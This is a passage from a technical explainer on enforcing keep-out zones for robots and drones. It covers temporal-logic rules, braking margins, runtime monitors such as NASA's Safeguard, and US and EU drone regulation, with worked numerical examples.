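Three such pixels carry a total penalty of 32.7, so the planner would cross them instead of taking a detour over 40 pixels of clear grass. The operator meant to forbid trees, but she has in effect only given them a penalty, which the model's uncertainty has reduced.

Perseverance's planner gives forbidden cells an infinite penalty, so it will take any detour, however long, to avoid them. An infinite penalty works badly with probabilities, because even a 1 percent chance of a tree would close a pixel, and perhaps the whole lawn. The designer would have to choose a threshold, such as treating anything above 5 percent as a tree. The limit would then be hard, but only for trees to which the model gives a probability above that threshold.

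Sakano and colleagues sensibly add a second check, which compares each proposed path with the written rules and sends the path back for repair if it breaks one. The check can catch a path through a tree only if the software that measures distances has detected the tree.

### Rules about time

Places and costs can't express an order of events, such as "stay out of the store until the supervisor clears it". For this, engineers use temporal logic, the notation in which Zhan and colleagues' language models had to write household safety rules. It starts with statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as K, "the robot is in the store", and C, "the supervisor's clearance is in force". It combines these with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and adds four operators for time:

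- G: always, from now on
- F: at some moment, now or later
- X: at the next moment
- U: until

"Always stay out of the store" becomes G(not K). A program checks a recorded run moment by moment, and a single moment in the store makes the formula false.

"Stay out of the store until it is cleared" becomes (not K) U C. The usual "strong" form of U also requires that the store is eventually cleared. If the supervisor goes home without clearing it, a robot that stayed outside all night has still broken the rule. The "weak" form drops that requirement and is almost certainly what the operator wants.

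Neither form protects the store after the first clearance. If the supervisor gives clearance at two o'clock and withdraws it at three, the robot may still go in at four. To prevent this, the operator needs the rule G(if K then C), which means that clearance must be in force whenever the robot is in the store.

### Ready-made patterns

Few operators could write such formulas unaided, so researchers have collected patterns, which are formulas with blanks to fill in. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, gathered 116 requirements from 14 published sources. They rewrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that turns a restricted form of English into temporal logic and uses the weak "until". Of the 116, 41 matched existing patterns and 52 were variations on them. The researchers also added five new patterns, one of them for keep-out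 zones:

G(if a then not l₁ and not l₂ …)

Here a is an action and each l is a zone. For Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, the action is moving, so the robot must not be in any of the zones while it moves.

The condition "while it moves" can trap a robot. Suppose the pump robot is parked and the operator draws a new zone that includes it. The robot obeys the rule while it stands still but breaks it as soon as it starts to leave. If its planner treats the rule as a hard constraint, the robot has to stay in the zone until the operator adds an exception for leaving.

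Only one of the 116 requirements fitted this keep-out zone pattern, but the five experts who reviewed the new patterns considered it especially important for safety. They had seen similar requirements for supply vehicles approaching the space station, lunar rovers near deep craters, and nuclear work. They also pointed out that the pattern can't express some rules, such as allowing a robot to cross a zone for a few seconds or requiring it to slow down near one.

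Even specialists can misjudge how strict a formula is. Under an older pattern, G(if a then G(not l)), a robot that has moved once may never enter the zone again, even if someone switches it off and carries it in. By the usual definition, G ("always") includes the present, which makes this pattern stricter than the formula from Etumi and colleagues. They consider theirs stricter because, in their view, the older one doesn't cover the moment of the action itself.

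### Scoring a breach

Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds measurements and clock times, so the operator can require the robot to stay at least 5 metres from the painters, or to leave a zone within 5 seconds. It also gives each run a score, called robustness, for how well it kept the rule. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate this score and uses it to plan how a drone should pass tools to workers on power lines.

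Suppose the pump robot must always stay at least 5 metres from the painters, and it records three distances.

| Reading | Distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 m | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Second | 4 m | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Third | 6 m | 6 − 5 = 1 |

For "always", the score is the smallest margin, which is −1. The negative sign means the robot broke the rule, and the 1 means it came one metre too close. For "at some moment", the score is the largest margin, which is 4. Two rules joined by "and" get the lower of their scores, and two joined by "or" get the higher.

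The score depends only on the worst reading, so a robot that spent the whole night 4 metres from the painters would also get −1. The score also leaves out any movement between readings. If the readings are 5 seconds apart and the robot can drive at 1.5 metres per second, it can cover 7.5 metres between them. After the second reading, it could have moved in from 4 metres to 1.25 and then out to 6, a total of 7.5 metres. The true breach would then be 3.75 metres instead of 1.

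When rules use different units, the choice of units can also change which violation looks worse. A robot one metre too close scores −1, and a robot driving 2 kilometres per hour too fast scores −2. In metres per second, the same speeding scores only about −0.56. The designer therefore has to decide how many kilometres per hour of speeding are as bad as being one metre too close.

### "Stay away from people eating"

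The operator may also want the robot to keep 3 metres away from people who are eating. She can't draw this zone in advance, because people at the plant have lunch wherever they like. The robot has to find them with its camera.

Sakano and colleagues' design is meant for rules like this. Their example is a drone that must not fly over red flowers but may fly over others. The vision model marks whatever the rules mention, and the software scores the path against the STL rules before and during the flight. The paper is a proposal and reports no results. The researchers translate the rules by hand and assume the translation is correct.

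Someone first has to decide what counts as eating. It might include a man drinking coffee, or a woman with a closed lunch box on her knees. The model then has to recognise it. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of the groups who are eating, and the robot passes ten such groups a night. If the misses are independent, it will miss at least one group on about 40 percent of nights.

The score would not show this, because the software calculates it from the people the model has found. If the model missed a group of people eating lunch, the robot could drive through the group and still record a perfect run. To find out how often this happens, the operator would need to check the robot's record against an independent one, such as a person's review of video from the site's cameras.

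### From a sentence to a formula

Language models can write the formulas, but the four that Zhan and colleagues tested got the meaning of many household rules wrong. Real requirements may be harder to translate, because the English often leaves out something the formula needs. Etumi and colleagues found many of the requirements they studied ambiguous and had to consult the source papers to understand them. Most often, they had to infer the timing. In one requirement, the probability that an aircraft leaves the taxiway must be "extremely low", and the formula sets it at no more than 0.001, a number that a translator could not have worked out from the sentence alone.

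Specialists make mistakes in translation too. Etumi and colleagues require at least one side of an aircraft's cockpit to be the flying side, but their formula requires at most one if its variable counts those sides. Another of their requirements keeps small satellites inside a two-metre cube, but its formula limits each coordinate to at most 2 and sets no lower limit, so a satellite 50 metres away in the negative direction would satisfy it. Sakano and colleagues describe a rule in their text about leaving grass within 5 seconds, but their list of rules applies it to sidewalks. Silano and colleagues say that an "and" rule holds if either part is true, although their formula correctly requires both.

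None of these slips affects the main argument of its paper. But they were published even though the English and the logic were only lines apart, so reading a formula next to its sentence is a weak check. Examples would probably work better. Software could show the operator a short run in which the robot enters the store after the supervisor has withdrawn clearance, and ask whether she meant to allow it.

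### Correct limits that fail together

Sensible limits can conflict. Sakano and colleagues' drone has one set of rules for normal flight and a stricter set for when the battery is low.

| Mode | Speed limit | Time allowed above a sidewalk | Widest sidewalk it can cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 km/h | 5 seconds | 6.9 m |
| Low battery | 3 km/h | 3 seconds | 2.5 m |

The last column is the product of the other two. At 3 kilometres per hour, or about 0.83 metres per second, the drone travels 2.5 metres in 3 seconds. Lowering both the speed and the time allowed above pedestrians therefore stops it from crossing a 4-metre sidewalk that it could cross before, even though each change seems cautious. If its landing place is on the other side, it now has no permitted way to get there. The design also has the drone pause and replan when it changes mode. If it is above a sidewalk at that point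 and replanning takes more than 3 seconds, the pause breaks the time limit.

When hard limits leave no route, the robot can identify which ones are responsible. Suppose the painters' zone closes the north road, a zone around an oil spill closes the south track, and the solvent store blocks the direct way. The software can plan again with each limit removed in turn. It would report that lifting any one of the three opens a route, and an operator who knows the painters left at six could remove their zone.

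The operator can also rank the limits beforehand. Silano and colleagues separate safety-critical rules from preferences, and their drone has to obey only the safety rules while it recovers from a disturbance. It may then approach the worker from a side he likes less, but still not from behind. They tested this in simulation. The operator needs to label the rules carefully, because the drone can break a safety rule labelled as a preference while it recovers.

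A limit can also be correct on one map and wrong on another. Suppose the operator marks the solvent store as a no-go zone on the site plan, but the robot navigates by a map made with its own laser scanner. If the two maps match at the gate but one is rotated by one degree, a zone 300 metres from the gate will be about 5 metres out of place. The robot will stay out of the misplaced zone but may drive through a corner of the real store.

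### Testing a set of limits

The hazards that nobody listed are the hardest to test for. Sakano and colleagues propose tests that would measure how often, and how badly, a robot breaks its rules. A robot that drove over a fire hose but kept every rule would pass, because no rule covers hoses. Almost all of Etumi and colleagues' experts noticed a related gap in the patterns, which didn't cover faults or recovery from them.

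Two people who know the plant can roughly estimate how many hazards are missing by walking round it separately and each making a list. Suppose one lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second person has found 12 of the first person's 20, or 60 percent. If that person also found 60 percent of all the hazards, the plant has 15 / 0.6 = 25. Together they have listed 23, so about two are missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because people who work in the same place tend to overlook the same things.

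A convincing test would examine the limits themselves, not whether the robot obeys them. Software would first check that every ordinary job has a permitted route, even with a low battery and any one road closed. It would then generate random routes that obey all the limits, and people who hadn't written the limits, such as the shift supervisor and the safety officer, would mark any they objected to. The routes need to be random because the planner might always choose the same safe road until a van blocks it. If the reviewers object to none of 300 routes, the true share of objectionable ones is very probably below 1 percent. The testers could also secretly delete a few limits to see whether the reviewers notice the bad routes that result.

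Reviewing 300 routes at 20 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes. The operator could draw twenty routes by hand in that time, at five minutes each. So if a robot makes the same twenty trips every night, writing limits and testing them properly may save no work. Limits are more useful when the trips vary or roads often close, but a site that changes that much will also need new limits, and its operator will have to repeat the test.

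## Enforcing keep-out zones while the robot moves

A set of limits can pass all of these tests and still fail because the robot doesn't stop at the boundary. The planner may have a bug, a gust may push a drone off its route, or the brakes may come on too late. Anyone who lets a machine choose its route needs some assurance that it will stay out of keep-out zones even when the planner is wrong.

### How much room a vehicle needs

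A moving vehicle can't stop on the spot, so the software has to act some distance before the boundary. While it detects the boundary and applies the brakes, which takes a time t, a vehicle with speed v covers a distance of vt. If it then slows at a steady rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v/2 × v/a = v²/(2a). The vehicle may also be closer to the boundary than its software calculates, by a position error of up to e. The margin it needs is therefore

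vt + v²/(2a) + e.

Take a drone that flies at 15 metres per second, reacts in half a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has a position error of up to 3 metres. It needs

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) + 3 = 7.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 33 metres.

Speed matters most because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 metres per second the drone needs 108 metres, and at 7.5 metres per second it needs about 12. Halving the reaction time at 30 metres per second would save less than 4 metres.

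Only the part of the drone's speed directed at a boundary affects how much room it needs to stop. A drone flying parallel to the edge needs just the 3 metres for position error, and one approaching at an angle of 30 degrees closes at 7.5 metres per second and needs about 12 metres. A simpler rule that kept the drone 33 metres from every boundary would never let it fly between two zones less than 66 metres apart. A rule based on closing speed permits more movement in a corridor, and Kim and Kim (2026) prove in *KEPT* that it permits every movement the simpler rule permits, as long as the simpler rule doesn't assume harder braking or a smaller error.

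The margin is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. If a tailwind halves the drone's braking, the drone needs another 22.5 metres to stop. With a position error as large as DART's, even a 100-metre margin would be too small.

### Three places to enforce a zone

The planner can exclude the solvent store from every route, as Perseverance's planner does with keep-out zones. Only the planner can also give the pump robot another route to the pump.

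The motion controller can check each command just before it reaches the wheels, and slow or turn the robot if the command would take it into the store. This protects against both badly planned routes and drift from the planned route. But the controller checks only a moment ahead, so the robot may stop at the boundary without a route round it.

An independent runtime monitor compares the robot's position with its own copy of the zone and can stop the robot through a separate circuit. This method is the crudest because it usually ends the mission, but it tolerates the most faults.

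| Fault | Planner | Motion controller | Independent monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in the planner puts the route through the zone | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Wind or loose ground pushes the robot off its route | Holds only if it replans in time | Usually holds | Usually holds |
| The main computer freezes | Fails | Fails | Holds, if it has its own computer and its own way to stop the robot |
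| The satellite position is wrong | Fails | Fails | Holds only with another source of position |
| The operator drew the zone in the wrong place | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Many commercial drones run their geofence inside the autopilot. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that such a fence shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so it fails when the autopilot fails. Most of these fences also rely on satellite positioning alone, and buildings can block or reflect the signals.

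*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, calls a geofence "conceptually simple". The geofence has to load the limits, keep the drone within them, spot an impending violation and act to avoid it. An autopilot that stops working can fail at the last three tasks at once. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed military helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and flew into protected airspace around Washington, D.C.

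### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Many motion controllers use a control barrier function to avoid braking as hard as possible at the last moment, which would leave no margin for small errors. The function's value, h, measures how much room the robot has to spare. One way to calculate h is to subtract the robot's stopping distance from its distance to the zone. While h is positive, the robot can still stop in time, and at zero it must brake fully.

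The controller limits how fast h may shrink. At each check, Δt seconds after the last one, it requires

new h ≥ (1 − αΔt) × old h,

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up its spare room. Kim and Kim use an α of 2 per second and check every hundredth of a second, so h may fall by at most 2 percent at a time. A robot that starts with one metre to spare must still have at least 98 centimetres after the first check, 13 centimetres after a second and nearly 2 centimetres after two seconds. It can get closer and closer to the limit without crossing it.

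When the planner sends a command that would break this rule, the controller replaces it with the closest command that doesn't. Otherwise it changes nothing. In Kim and Kim's simulated flights, it changed the command in about 6 percent of checks.

The mathematical guarantee that the robot stays out of the zone holds only if a permitted command always exists, the controller predicts the robot's response correctly, and the zone does not move. The first condition can fail if the robot was accelerating a moment earlier, because brakes take time to reach full force. In about 5 percent of checks, the software found no permitted command and braked as hard as it could. This kept the robot out of the zone every time, but the design did not ensure that it would.

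### Keep-out zones in smoke

Smoke and fog can make a laser scanner overestimate the distance to a wall, so a drone in a tunnel may measure its safety margin from the wrong place. Kim and Kim's system, KEPT, enlarges the keep-out zone around each wall according to how large the scanner's error is likely to be.

It applies KnowNo's ranking method to the scanner's errors in calibration cases where the researchers knew the true distance to the wall, and sets a margin that covers 90 percent of those errors. The researchers set a separate margin for each of four levels of smoke. In flight, the software would compare the number of laser pulses returning from each direction with the expected number, and choose the margin accordingly. A drone could then keep well away from a wall its scanner detects poorly and fly closer to one it detects clearly.

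They checked these margins on recordings from a real ground robot driving through smoke, where the margins covered the intended 90.0 percent of the dangerous points. A single margin for all conditions covered only 87.3 percent in the thickest smoke. By a slightly different count, KEPT's zones contained 91.8 percent of the dangerous points, compared with 56.5 percent for a fixed 30-centimetre buffer.

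The flights were simulated. Kim and Kim compared their system with the usual design, in which the planner treats the zone as an obstacle and adds its own buffer, but doesn't allow for the distance needed to brake if the zone grows. They also tested a braking rule in the planner alone and one in the motion controller alone. The table combines the results for 189 matched flights.

| Where the braking rule applies | Flights that entered the zone | Flights that reached the goal |
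|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (usual design) | 27 | 126 |
| Planner only | 7 | 126 |
| Motion controller only | 10 | 128 |
| Both | 8 | 132 |

A braking rule in either place prevented most of the entries, and adding a second had no measurable benefit. The differences in goals reached are also small enough to be chance. These results are little evidence against enforcing a zone more than once, because a second layer is mainly useful against faults such as a planner bug or a frozen computer, and the flights tested neither.

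The drone could enter a zone without crashing, because it would touch a wall only if it went at least 46 centimetres into the zone. The researchers had prepared the sequence of zones from earlier flights, so the simulation didn't test whether the drone could calculate them as it flew. The 90 percent figure applies to each point on the map, not to a whole flight. If a drone passed ten dangerous points and the errors were independent, its zones would cover all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

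Some designs reopen a blocked passage by accepting a lower level of confidence. Kim and Kim never let their software do this. That is reassuring, but it sometimes leaves the drone stranded. On 15 flights it never started because every plan passed too close to a zone. In clear air, with the wider of two clearances, it reached the goal on only 28 of 48 flights, compared with 41 for the usual design.

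### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. The complicated controller normally runs the robot, but a monitor switches control to the simple one when the robot gets too close to a limit. The general name for such designs is "runtime assurance." They let an operator use a planner that nobody can fully verify, such as a language model, because the robot's safety depends on the simpler parts.

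The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot out of the zone. If the pump robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs nearly 1.9 metres to stop, plus an allowance for its position error. Switching one metre from the solvent store would therefore be too late, even if the simple controller were perfectly reliable. If the monitor switches at ten metres, the robot may be unable to use the road beside the store.

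NASA's Safeguard applies this design to drones. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a device that works separately from the autopilot and has its own source of position data. For places where buildings interfere with GPS, they added a second positioning system using small radio transmitters on the ground.

Before take-off, the operator loads the zones as polygons. In flight, Safeguard uses two methods to check whether the drone is inside one. The first draws a line outward from the drone and counts how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The second follows the polygon's edge and counts how many times the edge goes around the drone. Engineers checked these methods with mathematical proofs, which helped them find awkward shapes that could have caused errors.

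Each zone has three boundaries. The hard boundary is the edge of the zone. The terminate boundary lies outside it, at the greatest distance the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight. The warning boundary is further out, by a factor the operator can adjust. The outer two move away from the zone as the drone speeds up. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can try to turn the drone away. At the terminate boundary, Safeguard bypasses the autopilot and triggers a separate mechanism, such as a parachute or a switch that cuts power to the motors.

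The team flight-tested this at NASA's Langley Research Center. An eight-rotor drone flew above a road at 8 metres per second, on a route that led into a keep-out zone over a junction. The warning made it stop and back away. It then tried the route twice more and backed away both times, closer to the zone than at first because it was flying more slowly. In another flight, the team simulated an autopilot that did not respond to any command. The drone flew past the warning boundary, and Safeguard forced it to land before it reached the zone. The team chose to land the drone rather than cut its power to avoid damaging it.

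*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes flights by another NASA team, which did cut the power. On two of the 48 flights, a device severed the wire to the motors as the drone approached the boundary. The drones were meant to work in a square of 50 by 50 metres, at up to 5 metres per second and 30 metres high, and the nearest boundary was 27 metres from the square.

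A simple calculation suggests that this was enough room. Ignoring air resistance, a drone takes about 2.5 seconds to fall 30 metres, and at 5 metres per second it travels about 12 metres forward in that time. A 15-knot wind, the strongest the team planned for, could carry it about 19 metres if the drone drifted at the full speed of the wind. But two falls are too few to show how much the landing point varies. The team also greatly reduced the position error by moving the GPS antennas from a tray underneath the drone to the top.

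Cutting power can require a wider margin than braking. The drone in the first example, flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 30 metres, would travel about 37 metres as it fell, so its margin would have to grow from 33 metres to about 48.

Companies also sell devices of this kind. Thales' *ScaleFlyt Geocaging* describes an add-on with its own GPS receiver and a connection to a termination system separate from the flight controls. The company promises that the drone will "never fly outside the defined cage", which is too strong a claim for any system whose margin depends on the wind and on an estimate of the drone's position.

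### A small network that engineers can verify

Safeguard compares a position with a map, which is simple enough to verify, but a learned model that turns pictures and words into movements is far too large for current verification tools. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the work between a large model and a small neural network.

The large model reduces the instruction and the camera picture to a short list of numbers. The small network combines that list with readings from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and picks the robot's next action. Before the robot is used, a program searches for ranges of sensor readings in which the small network always picks a safe action, whatever numbers the large model sends. If the large model mistakes a glass door for an opening, the robot should still stop, provided its safety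 sensors detect the glass. Outside the certified ranges, a separate check called a shield replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

In simulation, no shielded robot broke a safety rule. Task success fell little or not at all for three of the four systems, but it dropped from 80.1 to 68.2 percent for the fourth, which used an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model. The shield changed only about 1 percent of that system's actions, so even rare interventions can cause many missions to fail.

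Corsi and colleagues also tested a physical wheeled robot indoors. Over 18 runs it reached its goal 61.1 percent of the time, with or without the shield. It collided in 27.8 percent of runs without the shield and in none with it. That is encouraging, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15 percent would complete 18 runs without a collision about one time in twenty. The certificate is also statistical. For the physical robot, the target was 97.6 percent confidence that no more than 0.5 percent of the certified range was unsafe.

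The method covers only rules that can be written in terms of the safety sensors' readings. One of the simulated robots used its position as a safety reading, so the operator could probably enforce a boundary around the solvent store. She couldn't enforce "stay away from people eating", because a laser distance doesn't show whether someone is having lunch. Corsi and colleagues give a similar example, a rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table.

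### Safe now, stuck later

A robot can obey every limit and still end up with no permitted way to finish. Suppose the pump robot has enough charge to drive 500 metres and sets off for a pump 300 metres from its charger. Each metre of the drive is safe, but after 250 metres the robot no longer has enough charge to return by road. The only route back within its range may then be the short cut through the solvent store.

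Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a monitor that predicts where a car will be over the next few steps before the car carries out a command. The monitor rejects the command if the car would become unsafe, enter a restricted region, or be unable to visit its checkpoints and reach its goal with its remaining fuel. If it rejects a command, the car stays in its lane and slows down.

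The new monitor was tested in a highway simulator with a planner deliberately made to issue faulty commands. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 percent of its missions and entered a restricted region in 31 percent of runs. A Simplex monitor that checked only for immediate driving dangers left both figures unchanged, because its rules didn't cover checkpoints or regions. The new monitor raised mission success to 73 percent and cut entries into restricted regions to 15 percent of runs.

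Success rose from 52 percent when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72 percent when it predicted four, but predicting eight steps barely raised it further. At four steps, the monitor also rejected 8 percent of good commands in runs without faults.

An entry rate of 15 percent is far too high for a zone that matters. In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the monitor had already intervened, but slowing down in heavy traffic didn't get the car back to a checkpoint it was about to miss. Only six of those missions involved a restricted region. The car entered one in about 16 of the 108 runs, so about ten missions apparently counted as successful despite an entry. The method is useful for detecting a dead end early, but the robot would still need something else to keep it out of the solvent store.

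### A zone that appears in flight

When a keep-out zone is added during a mission, a planner that receives the update in time can avoid a dead end by finding another route. Airbus tested this in Alabama with the MQ-72C, an autonomous cargo helicopter. TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'* reports that on one of five demonstration flights, the aircraft encountered a newly added restricted area and planned a route around it. A pilot was on board for safety and, according to Airbus, never had to take over.

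These were physical flights, but Airbus's account leaves out how far ahead the zone was when it appeared and how close the helicopter came to it. Those distances determine how hard the test was. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 600 metres just to brake, so it couldn't stop before a zone that appeared 400 metres ahead.

The aircraft is still a prototype. Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) describes a test in Texas in which people more than 20 kilometres from the main team took control of it, commanded autonomous manoeuvres and handed it back. Transferring control this way would be useful for delivering supplies, but operators also have to check that a keep-out zone entered at one control station has reached the other.

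A new zone can also appear around the vehicle itself. A planner that treats the zone as a hard constraint may then reject every movement, as with the parked pump robot under Etumi and colleagues' pattern. KEPT has a rule for exiting such a zone. In its simulated flights, growing zones left the drone's planned position too close to a boundary 362 times. The software moved the planned position back out in 315 of those cases and recovered from the rest by resetting it.

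### What to do at the boundary

Software that detects an imminent breach still needs a response. Each of the usual ones is dangerous somewhere.

| Response | Suits | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot on a quiet road | On a railway crossing, in a traffic lane or in rising water |
| Hold position | A multicopter with plenty of charge | When the battery is low or the position estimate is wrong |
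| Return | A vehicle with a clear route home that someone has checked | When another zone or a hill lies on the way |
| Cut power | A drone out of control over an empty field | Above people, traffic or the solvent store |

Some vehicles can't perform every response. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it circles to hold its position. At 15 metres per second, banked at 30 degrees, its circle has a radius of about 40 metres. If it heads straight at a zone, it needs those 40 metres to turn, plus 7.5 for its reaction time and 3 for position error. The total is about 50 metres, compared with 33 for the drone that can brake.

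Returning home is a poor choice if a wrong position estimate caused the breach, because the vehicle will use the same estimate to find its way back. It may also cross ground that nobody has cleared of people while it is still faulty.

Dill and colleagues consider it acceptable to cut a drone's power where a crash would be acceptable, such as over an uninhabited field. Near people, they suggest stopping the motors and opening a parachute. A parachute makes the landing gentler but needs more room. A drone descending at 5 metres per second from a height of 30 metres takes six seconds to land, and in that time a 15-knot wind can carry it about 46 metres.

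The best response also depends on what has failed. If the autopilot still works, turning away does little harm, while cutting the power would destroy a drone that had merely come too close. If the autopilot has stopped responding, commanding it to turn away is useless. Safeguard's two outer boundaries suit both cases, because the device first tries to turn the drone away and cuts the power only if it keeps coming. The operator still has to choose both responses to suit the site. At the chemical plant, for example, a drone that loses power on its way to the solvent store may miss the store and fall on the painters.

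### Switching off a check on Martian day 1347

People sometimes weaken a safeguard on purpose. On Martian day 1347, JPL's planners switched off a standard fault check so that Perseverance could finish crossing the featureless ground near the crater rim.

This measurement had worked 99.83 percent of the time over the mission, according to Maimone and colleagues. On that 75-metre stretch it failed 34 times, 42 percent of all its failures up to December 2025. Two drives ended early there, and the second had 21 failures in 50 metres. The ground was firm, so the failures were not a sign that the wheels were sinking.

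The looser check that replaced it required one successful measurement every 20 metres. This still guarded against slip but made the rover's position less certain. If the wheels had slipped the whole way between two measurements, its position estimate could have been wrong by up to 20 metres, so a keep-out zone would have needed 20 metres of extra margin.

The measurement kept failing for the first 26 metres of the drive, so the standard check would very probably have stopped the rover a third time. The measurement worked normally again once the rover reached more varied ground.

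If a rover relaxed a check by itself whenever that check had ended several drives in a row, it would also have relaxed the check at Summerland Trail, where the wheels really were slipping.

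## What law and policy require a person to fix in advance

When JPL's planners switched off Perseverance's fault check, they put only the rover at risk. On Earth, drones and driverless cars move among people who never agreed to the risk, so governments require operators to decide some things before the machine moves, however well its software performs. The problem is hardest for weapons, because the machine may be left to choose whom to kill.

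The rules differ in who sets the limit and what happens when the machine reaches it. Some require the machine to turn back, and others only require it to warn someone. A rule can also require nothing of the machine and penalise the operator afterwards.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight in the United States

US drone operators generally need a special permission, called a waiver, to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, proposed replacing these waivers with permanent rules called Part 108. The rules would cover flights for purposes such as package delivery, farming and surveying (FAA, 2025).

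Part 108 was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to issue the final rule, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that a White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry audience that the public version was "very much what's coming". The proposal is therefore a reasonable guide to the final rule, though details could still change.

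Under the proposal, the FAA would approve the area where an operator flies, and she could choose routes within it. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says she would have to submit the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and the take-off, landing and loading locations. She would also need a procedure for a lost radio link. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and could not cross large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

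A "flight coordinator", who would not need a pilot's certificate, would oversee the drone during the flight and intervene if necessary. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) describes coordinators as giving high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly. They would work like the pump robot's operator when she gives it a goal and has no joystick. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that, as drones become more autonomous, the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease".

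Many operators objected that this removes a safeguard and would stop businesses that rely on skilled pilots from flying. Their case is good for a single drone inspecting a radio mast, which a pilot can watch closely and take over at once, but weaker for large fleets. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) reports that a company could fly up to 100 delivery drones under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation. If it employed five coordinators, each would be responsible for 20 drones but could fly only one at a time by hand.

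The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. Nilsson explains that coordinators may not have more drones than they can safely manage, in emergencies as well as in normal flight. This limit is sensible but hard to apply, because estimates of how many drones one person can supervise vary widely.

Other operators objected to the area approvals. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and its allies argued that reviewing every area "effectively becomes another waiver system", and commenters asked for clear criteria that operators could apply themselves. Self-assessment would be faster, but a review gives someone outside the company a chance to notice a badly placed boundary before a drone reaches it.

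The FAA's summary includes no requirement for a warning or an automatic block at the edge of the approved area. The operator would be responsible, and would have to record each flight path and report any malfunction that took a drone into an unauthorised area. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards agreed by the industry, which could still require automatic blocking.

### Europe's geo-awareness

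In the European Union, more of the limit is built into the aircraft. Regulation 2019/945, which sets product standards for drones, requires geo-awareness in classes C1 to C3, which include most camera drones above the lightest class. The drone must be able to load the zones that national authorities publish, and it must warn the pilot when it is about to breach one or when its position estimate is too poor for geo-awareness to work.

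Geo-awareness warns the pilot but does not stop the aircraft from entering the zone. A manufacturer may add a function that blocks entry, provided it doesn't make the flight less safe and the pilot can see when it is doing so.

The European regulation is stricter for class C6, which covers drones for certain flights beyond the pilot's sight. A C6 drone must have a means of keeping itself inside a volume of airspace that the operator programs, whereas for the state's keep-out zones the rules require a warning to the pilot.

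That difference is reasonable, because a warning helps only if someone can act on it in time. The drone that needs 33 metres to stop from 15 metres per second must start braking within about 11 seconds of passing a point 200 metres outside a zone. A pilot at the controls can easily turn it in that time, but a coordinator with 20 drones must first notice the warning, find the right drone on her screen and work out whether it has permission to enter. If Part 108 becomes law as proposed, operators who rely on warnings alone will probably find them inadequate for large fleets.

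### Should the maker, the operator or the state hold the limit?

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's civil drones, used to enforce more than either regulator required. Its drones would not fly into certain zones, such as those around major airports, unless the company had unlocked the zone for the pilot. In January 2025 DJI announced that it would replace these enforced zones in the United States with warnings based on the FAA's maps. It had begun a similar change in Europe the year before. A US pilot who reaches such a zone now sees an alert and can choose to continue.

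DJI argued that the operator should have the final say because the law holds the operator responsible, and that the FAA had never required manufacturers to build in geofences. Brendan Schulman, who had led DJI's policy work, criticised the change, arguing that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety and that its loss would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules.

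Both arguments have some force. If the chemical plant has a no-fly zone, a block in every DJI drone keeps out a hobbyist who didn't know about the zone. Until someone lifts the block, it also stops the plant's own inspection drone, and perhaps a fire brigade's drone during a fire there.

Suppose that, of the flights that come near a zone, 500 have permission to enter and 100 would enter by mistake. If a warning stops 80 of the mistaken flights and a block stops all 100, the block prevents 20 more intrusions but delays 500 legitimate flights, or 25 for each additional intrusion prevented. The block is therefore worthwhile if an intrusion does more than 25 times as much harm as a delay, which is very likely true near a runway and doubtful over a quiet park. A quick way to unlock the zone would shorten the delays and strengthen the case for a block.

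These numbers are invented, and the most important is the share of mistaken pilots who obey a warning. Researchers could estimate it by comparing unauthorised DJI flights near US airports before and after January 2025. They would have to divide each count by the total number of flights, because drone use may have grown in that time.

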